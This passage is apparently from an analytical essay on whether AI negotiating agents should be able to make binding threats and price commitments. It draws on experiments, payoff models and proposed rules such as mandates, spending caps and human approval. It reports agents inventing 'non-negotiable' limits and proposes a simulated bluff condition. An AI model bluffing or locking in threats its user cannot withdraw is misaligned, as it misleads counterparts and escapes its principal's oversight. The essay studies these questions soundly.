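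These experiments therefore can't show that users would lose nothing if their agents couldn't bind themselves. A visible lock might lose fewer deals than a harsh tone, because the agent can explain it politely, or it might lose more, because an agent that has misjudged the buyer can't back down. The success of the Bayesian agents doesn't show that users need binding threats either, because those agents never made any.

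The evidence is more useful on whether an agent needs to be nasty. Aggressive instructions brought no clear benefit in Project Deal, and coldness led to fewer deals in the competition. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* adds that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end in deadlock. Designers can probably stop agents from insulting or browbeating people without putting users at much of a disadvantage.

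Three experiments described earlier come closer to testing commitment. In the one by Erdogan and colleagues, the rules sometimes let only one side make an offer, which made that offer final. GPT-5.1 sellers took nearly all the gains when they made the offer and almost none when the buyer did. This is strong evidence that a final offer can be worth a great deal when the other side believes it is final. But the rules bound both sides, so no agent had to decide whether to bind itself or prove that it had. Each agent also knew what the good was worth to the other, which removed most of the risk of demanding too much.

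Wyse and colleagues gave agents contracts that a program reliably carried out, binding both players to promises they had agreed to make. A locked minimum price is different because one side imposes it on the other. Pan and colleagues instead observed agents calling a price "non-negotiable" with nothing to back it up. Such claims had almost no relationship to the agents' payouts.

What remains to be measured is the value of a commitment that an agent's principal chooses and its counterpart can verify.

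### An experiment that would measure commitment

A good test would hold everything else constant. Researchers could have agents sell many different items, using the same model for every seller and every buyer, and randomly give each seller's agent one of four kinds of minimum price:

- **None.** The agent knows its principal's reservation price and tries to do as well as it can.
- **A claim.** The agent says that it has a higher minimum, but it is free to accept less.
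- **A secret lock.** The platform blocks any sale below the minimum, and the buyer's agent doesn't know.
- **A visible lock.** The platform blocks such sales and confirms this to the buyer's agent before bargaining starts.

Half of the agents in each group would be warm and half would be harsh. Comparing visible locks with secret ones would show what it is worth to be believed, since both kinds of agent refuse exactly the same offers. Comparing claims with visible locks would show how much proof adds to words. And if harsh agents did worse under all four arrangements, that would be a cost of harshness and not of commitment. (The claim is a bluff, which is acceptable in a simulation where the agents are bargaining over imaginary goods.)

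The researchers shouldn't set the minimum prices if they know what each buyer would pay. The seller or the seller's agent should choose them, using only the information a seller normally has.

The experiment should also vary who can lock a price. Suppose both parties know that the bicycle is worth $60 to the seller and $100 to the buyer. If neither can lock a price, assume that they split the gains evenly. Purely self-interested agents would then get these results:

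| Who locks a price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $20 |
| Only the seller, at $99 | $39 | $1 |
| Only the buyer, at $61 | $1 | $39 |
| Both at once, at those prices | $0 | $0 |

A seller whose agent can't bind itself does well in the first row and badly in the third, so an experiment that locked only the seller's price would miss the most important comparison. Real results may be less extreme. People often turn down very uneven offers even when refusing costs them money, and a user with a veto might tell her agent to reject a bicycle deal that leaves her only $1 better off. If so, a locked price of $99 would often fail, and sellers would learn to lock lower prices.

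Researchers could then change the fallback by adding a second buyer, and run some of the negotiations repeatedly between agents that remember each other. After some of the prices have been locked, they should also introduce surprises, such as a crack in the bicycle's frame, because a test without them would make locking look better than it is. The main result should be each principal's average gain with failed sales included, because an average over completed deals alone would overstate the value of any tactic that drives buyers away.

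Such a test wouldn't need to be enormous. The $80 floor described earlier gains the seller $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation of the gain is $10. By the usual rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference between two groups takes about

16 × (10 / 1)² = 1,600 negotiations in each group

Four kinds of minimum price and two styles bring the total to 12,800 negotiations, about 7% as many as in the competition. The test would need somewhat more than that, because repeated runs of one model on one item tend to give similar results. It would also need several current models, since GPT-4o-mini may not be typical in how readily it walks away.

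A smaller version should use real people and their own belongings, as Project Deal did. It would show whether people choose sensible minimum prices, and how they feel when a locked agent turns down an offer they would have taken. Researchers would have to measure each person's gains as well as their satisfaction, because people with weaker agents in Project Deal were just as content with their deals as people with stronger ones.

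## What a ban on binding threats would cost, by how much it covers

Until researchers run such a test, any estimate of how much users would lose under a ban on binding threats has to start from a model. One simple model is a game in which two agents divide $100 for their principals.

### A game over $100

Before they start talking, each agent either binds itself to demand $80 or stays flexible, without knowing what the other has chosen. If only one binds itself, it gets $80 and the flexible agent accepts the remaining $20. Two flexible agents get $50 each. Two bound agents can't agree, so neither gets anything.

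An agent that expects its counterpart to be flexible should bind itself, because $80 is better than $50. If it expects the counterpart to be bound, it should stay flexible, because $20 is better than nothing. When the two sides are alike and have no way to settle which of them gives way, the equilibrium is for each to bind itself with a probability p that makes both choices equally good for the other:

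(1 − p) × $80 = p × $20 + (1 − p) × $50

The solution is p = 60%, and each side expects 40% × $80 = $32. The remaining $36 is lost because 36% of the time both agents are bound and reach no deal.

Now suppose that some agents can't bind themselves and that everyone knows which ones. The table shows what a user can expect.

| | Other side can bind itself | Other side can't |
|---|---|---|
| User's agent can bind itself | $32 | $80 |
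| User's agent can't | $20 | $50 |

If only the user's agent loses the power to make binding threats, the user loses $12, because the other side can safely demand $80 every time. If both sides lose it, each gains $18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by keeping an option that both would be better off without. A company that banned binding threats only for its own agents would therefore hurt its customers, but a law or marketplace rule that banned them for all agents would help those customers.

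Such a rule wouldn't have to reach everyone. If a share s of counterparts can still bind themselves, a user whose agent can't expects

s × $20 + (1 − s) × $50 = $50 − $30s

This is more than $32 as long as s is below 60%. A marketplace might bring s well below 60% by refusing to lock anyone's prices, though some traders would find other devices, such as a deposit that goes to charity. Two parties can also agree to a ban for a single negotiation. Schelling notes that when both sides could stake their reputations in public and both fear a deadlock, they may try to agree on secrecy.

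### Changing the assumptions

The $80 demand is arbitrary. The next table recalculates the equilibrium for other demands.

| Demand | How often each side binds itself | Each side expects | Cost of a one-sided ban | Gain to each side from a universal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20% | $48 | $8 | $2 |
| $70 | 40% | $42 | $12 | $8 |
| $80 | 60% | $32 | $12 | $18 |
| $90 | 80% | $18 | $8 | $32 |

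A one-sided ban never costs its user more than $12.50 in this equilibrium, because larger demands also cause more deadlocks, which the ban lets the user avoid. The value of a universal ban goes from small to large as agents' demands become more extreme.

These figures also assume that the two sides can't coordinate. If sellers customarily name a fixed price, as in most shops, the seller gets $80 and the buyer gets $20, without deadlocks. A universal ban then creates no value and only moves $30 from the seller to the buyer.

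A deadlock may also end in a late deal instead of no deal. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments wear off at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. Suppose that in the $100 game this delay wastes $40, leaving each side with $30 on average after a clash. Each side then does better by binding itself whatever the other does. It gets $80 instead of $50 if the other side doesn't bind itself, and $30 instead of $20 if the other side does. Both sides therefore bind themselves every time and get $30 each. A one-sided ban costs the banned side $10, and a universal ban gains each side $20, which is close to the original result.

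Reducing the damage from clashes only slightly makes both sides worse off. If a clash leaves each side with $10 instead of nothing, each binds itself 75% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from $32 to $27.50.

People may handle the power to commit better than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, one player proposed how to divide €12 and the other could accept or refuse. If the responder refused, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share, and in another both players could. A purely selfish responder should have insisted on €10, but responders asked for about half or slightly more, and when both players could commit, both tended to choose an even split. By the later rounds they wasted almost none of the money, while players who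 couldn't commit still lost some to rejected offers.

If both agents in the $100 game bound themselves to $50, a universal ban would gain them nothing. But Chlaß and Miettinen's players knew the amount they were dividing, so they could both work out an equal split, whereas the bicycle seller doesn't know what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. Chlaß and Miettinen also think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the players' restraint, and an agent told to maximise its user's payoff may have neither.

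### Committing without looking

AI agents might try to avoid deadlocks by making their commitments conditional. For example, an agent could bind itself to demand $80 but accept $50 if the other agent has done the same. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) considers advanced AIs that can make such commitments.

Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for making demands that can depend on the other agent's program. Before then, it can commit to part of a program, find out what the other agent has committed to, avoid finding out, or spend time preparing. Bargaining starts when both programs are known. If the demands they produce are compatible, the agents have a deal. If not, each agent does what its program specifies for that case, such as leaving or starting a conflict.

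In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to explain why such agents might not look at each other's commitments and adjust. Bob could look up Alice's program and ask only for what it leaves him. But Alice has a reason to demand more from anyone who looks first, because they are probably prepared to give way. She has the same reason to demand more from a program that backs down whenever demands conflict. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a deadlock.

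Schelling describes an accidental version of this problem, in which two parties bargain by letter and each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's. DiGiovanni's agents can learn about each other's commitments but may choose not to.

This also makes the 60% figure doubtful as a forecast. In an equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best response to what the other actually does, but these agents have a motive to avoid the information that would let them predict each other. Past behaviour may not help much either if the stakes were lower. If each agent thinks the other is less than 60% likely to bind itself, both will bind themselves and get nothing, and a one-sided ban would have left the user $20 better off. If each thinks the chance is above 60%, both will stay flexible and get $50, and the ban would have cost the user $30.

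DiGiovanni's model leaves out several things that matter for ordinary users. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information. It covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation, and it doesn't represent the choices of developers, who would have to implement any ban. The model gives good reason to doubt that smarter agents will stop deadlocking on their own, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will deadlock.

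It also suggests a remedy short of a ban, a "renegotiation program" that can settle a clash on better terms, but only if the other side hasn't raised its demand in the hope of leniency. This condition is meant to prevent the problem with the $10 consolation, which encouraged both sides to bind themselves more often.

A one-sided ban gives the user only limited protection. Its defenders could argue that a known inability sometimes protects a bargainer. Schelling writes that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and mentions governments that may get aid because they can't collect taxes. But the bargainers in his examples benefit from being unable to pay or give way, and an agent under a ban can always give way. A counterpart that knows this has no deadlock to fear, so the user gets a guaranteed $20 instead of an average of $32 with a 36% chance of nothing. Someone who badly needs a deal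 might reasonably prefer the guaranteed $20.

### Four restrictions compared

A designer doesn't have to choose between banning every binding threat and allowing them all. Four possible restrictions are:

- an honesty rule, under which the agent may not threaten anything it wouldn't do;
- a later-interest rule, under which it may not commit itself to a threat that would hurt its principal to carry out;
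- a courts-only rule, under which it may harm the other side only through the courts or through sanctions both sides have agreed to;
- a full ban, the blanket incapacity described at the start, under which it can't make any binding threat.

The table shows which threats each restriction would still allow. Wrongful threats, such as the one to publish the flatmate's photographs, are forbidden in every case. Refusing a deal or blocking an account doesn't count as harm.

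| Use | Honesty rule | Later-interest rule | Courts-only rule | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking away | All except bluffs | When leaving suits the user | All, including price floors | When leaving suits the user |
| Penalty clauses | All | Those worth collecting | All | Those worth collecting, if the user can waive them |
| Enforcing a claim | All sincere threats | Worthwhile lawsuits, complaints and reviews | Lawsuits, even loss-making ones | Worthwhile lawsuits, complaints and reviews |
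| Deterring attacks | All sincere threats | Blocking, and reports that prevent a repeat | Blocking, lawsuits and agreed penalties | Blocking, and reports that prevent a repeat |

The honesty rule disadvantages users the least. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents that invented "non-negotiable" limits gained almost nothing by doing so, and American law already holds debt collectors to a similar standard. But the rule doesn't prevent deadlocks, because an agent with a locked demand is telling the truth when it says it can't back down.

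The courts-only rule doesn't prevent them either, since a locked refusal involves no harm that the rule covers. The rule would also let an agent that is locked into suing extract almost $240 for a $100 claim, while stopping a diner from threatening to post an honest review over $12 of cold soup. It is most useful against attacks, where a court or marketplace can examine the evidence before anyone suffers for an agent's mistake.

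The later-interest rule and the full ban have similar effects, since both rule out price floors and loss-making lawsuits. But the later-interest rule allows a lock when carrying out the threat would suit the user anyway. For example, a seller with a rival bid of $90 could lock his price at $90 and keep the bid to himself, whereas under a full ban he would have to show the buyer the bid.

The later-interest rule must cover only threats, because a rule that also covered other commitments would prevent agents from making most useful contracts. For example, a contractor who agrees to pay $800 for finishing late commits himself to something he may regret.

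### What a full ban would really take away

Supporters of a full ban could argue that users would lose little. Threats to take a real outside option, file a worthwhile lawsuit or invoke a penalty that a court will enforce are credible without any commitment, so users would lose only price floors and threats of retaliation that would also hurt them.

The argument works best for outside options. A $90 bid raises the price of the bicycle to $90 whether or not the agent can bind itself.

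The argument is less convincing for lawsuits. Under a ban, the tenant with the blurred photograph could still get a little over $350 from her landlord, but an agent bound to hold out could get her nearly $1,000. The ban could therefore cost her up to $650, though how much of that she deserves is debatable, since she would probably lose in court. The tenant whose landlord has moved abroad has a stronger complaint, because her claim is good and she gets nothing without a binding threat.

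Penalty clauses would still work under a ban if the penalty is more than the cost of collecting it. If going to court costs the café owner $300, she will claim her $800, but the contractor could ignore a $200 penalty. A deposit with a neutral holder would solve this. Even a full ban could allow such a deposit if the owner may waive the payment, because the contractor has made a promise and she is free to release him from it.

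Designers could use this difference to separate promises from threats, by letting an agent bind itself only when the other side can release it. A buyer would release the bicycle seller from his $85 floor at once, so the floor would be useless.

A broader ban on every lock and deposit would do far more harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the inability to make credible commitments as a key reason rational parties sometimes fail to cooperate, and proposes giving agents access to escrow, legal contracts and similar devices. The ban would also rule out the coded contracts that helped players cooperate in Wyse and colleagues' experiment.

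A ban on binding price floors would cost some sellers more than others. A seller who knew little about the buyer would lose nothing if he could get an even split instead. A seller facing a skilled haggler would lose $5, and one who knew that the buyer valued the bicycle at $90 or more would lose $12.50. The florist would lose at most $35 a year by giving up costly retaliation.

### The case for a full ban

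The main arguments for a full ban come from writers who don't propose one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, calls the ability to make commitments "dual-use" because it also helps extortionists. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can prove that he will restore the victim's data after payment. The survey also warns of commitment races, in which parties hurry to make incompatible commitments. But it recommends setting out where agents may make commitments and which kinds they may make.

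Someone arguing for a broader ban could point to the $36 that deadlocks destroy in the $100 game, and could add that every narrower rule depends on difficult judgments. Under the later-interest rule, for instance, an agent has to predict whether carrying out a threat will suit its user, and nobody can correct a wrong prediction once the agent has locked itself in. The survey's most extreme example of this danger is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

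The argument that binding threats destroy value strongly supports a ban that covers most agents, provided that AI agents don't settle on even splits as people did. It doesn't support a ban by one company, whose users would get $20 while their counterparts took $80.

Preventing extortion is a weaker reason for a ban. Committed criminals can use software that doesn't enforce the ban, and a scheduled post is enough to make many threats automatic. A ban on ordinary agents would mainly stop people who might make a binding threat in anger because the tool was available. Designers can deal with many of those cases by forbidding agents to carry out the wrongful act itself, and potential victims have other defences, such as surrogate goals.

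The worry about misjudged boundaries is harder to answer. A full ban also needs a boundary, because someone has to distinguish binding threats from binding promises. But mistaking a promise for a threat loses the user a deal, while wrongly judging a threat safe may start a process that nobody can stop. This favours a simple rule for threats that could do serious harm, though it matters much less when an agent is negotiating the price of a bicycle.

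### The case for permission

The case for allowing binding threats starts from loyalty to the user, because an agent that gives up bargaining power its user could legitimately have is a worse representative. Even *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* accepts that the ability to commit, if used carefully, generally makes a party more powerful. Some experimental evidence supports this. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 study by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which one player could send a delegate whose incentives the other player could see, and sending one helped whichever player did it.

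But loyalty to one user calls for a different policy than loyalty to all of them. A company whose agents often negotiate with each other has customers on both sides. If binding demands leave each customer with $32 instead of $50, the company would serve them better by supporting a ban that also covers its competitors.

Supporters of permission can also appeal to unequal bargaining power. Michelle Vaccaro, one of the researchers behind the large negotiating competition, raised a related concern with the Financial Times, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). She said powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Colliander also reports that in Project Swap, upgrading an agent from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus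 improved its results six times as much as telling it to be ruthless.

Vaccaro was discussing access to models, but a similar problem arises with commitments. An insurance company can stake its reputation on never raising an offer, which its customer usually can't do. A ban that applied only to AI agents would leave the company with that advantage and stop the customer's agent from making binding threats that might have helped her.

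How much it would have helped depends on who commits first. If the insurer has already bound itself to take $80, her agent does best to accept $20, as it would under a ban. Binding itself as well would get her nothing. The power helps only if she can use it before the insurer commits, or if the insurer has a reason to hold back because she could use it. A customer facing a company that never backs down would gain more from a competing insurer, or from a regulator who limits the company's demands.

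### Signed mandates, spending caps and human approval

A designer can also allow binding threats and control them through the user. Anthropic's idea of a signed brief for the agent, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney, is one such measure. According to the October 2026 Financial Times report on Anthropic's talks with law firms, the company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

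A signed mandate would help show what the user authorised, though it wouldn't make a wrongful threat acceptable. It could, for example, allow the agent to refuse any offer and to file a small claim if the fee is under $100, but forbid it to mention the police.

A mandate also depends on how well the agent understands its user. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need certification like that required of human brokers and advisers, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding seems more useful for threats, because an agent could pass a general examination and still not realise that a particular tenant would rather lose $300 than fall out with her landlord.

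Mandates can themselves become binding threats. If the buyer can see that the seller's mandate forbids a price below $85, and the seller can't sign a new one before the listing closes, the seller has recreated his price floor. To prevent this, a designer would have to let the seller change the mandate at any time.

Spending caps have the same weakness. A cap limits how much a mistaken agent can lose, and an agent that may spend only $100 can't start a lawsuit that costs $1,500. But a visible cap that nobody can raise in time can also strengthen the agent's bargaining position, as it did for Schelling's house buyer when his board authorised $16,000. Schelling also says that American negotiators gain a firm position when the law limits what they may concede and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it.

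This could make a ban unfair to sellers. Designers have good reason to cap what buying agents can spend, so they might well exempt caps while prohibiting price floors. Only buyers could then bind themselves, which would give them $80 every time in the $100 game. Keeping the cap private and letting the user raise it would avoid this. A cap also wouldn't prevent threats that take no money to carry out, such as publishing the photographs.

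The effect of human approval depends on when the agent asks for it. If the user approves a threat before the agent binds itself, she can consider the cost of following through, and the threat remains credible. If the agent has to ask again before carrying out the threat, she can back down, so requiring a second approval has much the same effect as a full ban when the threat would cost her money to carry out.

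Approval can also fail as a safeguard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A user who gets 30 approval requests a day from her agent may trust it just as much.

A person who is hard to persuade can even make the agent's position more rigid. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the members will expect close to $2 and the officials can't settle for $1.60. An agent could do something similar by requiring approval from the user's stubborn business partner.

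An agent should therefore ask for approval before it makes a threat that it can't withdraw, and explain in a sentence what the user would lose if the agent carried it out. It can turn down a poor offer or mention a rival bid without asking, because the user can still change her mind.
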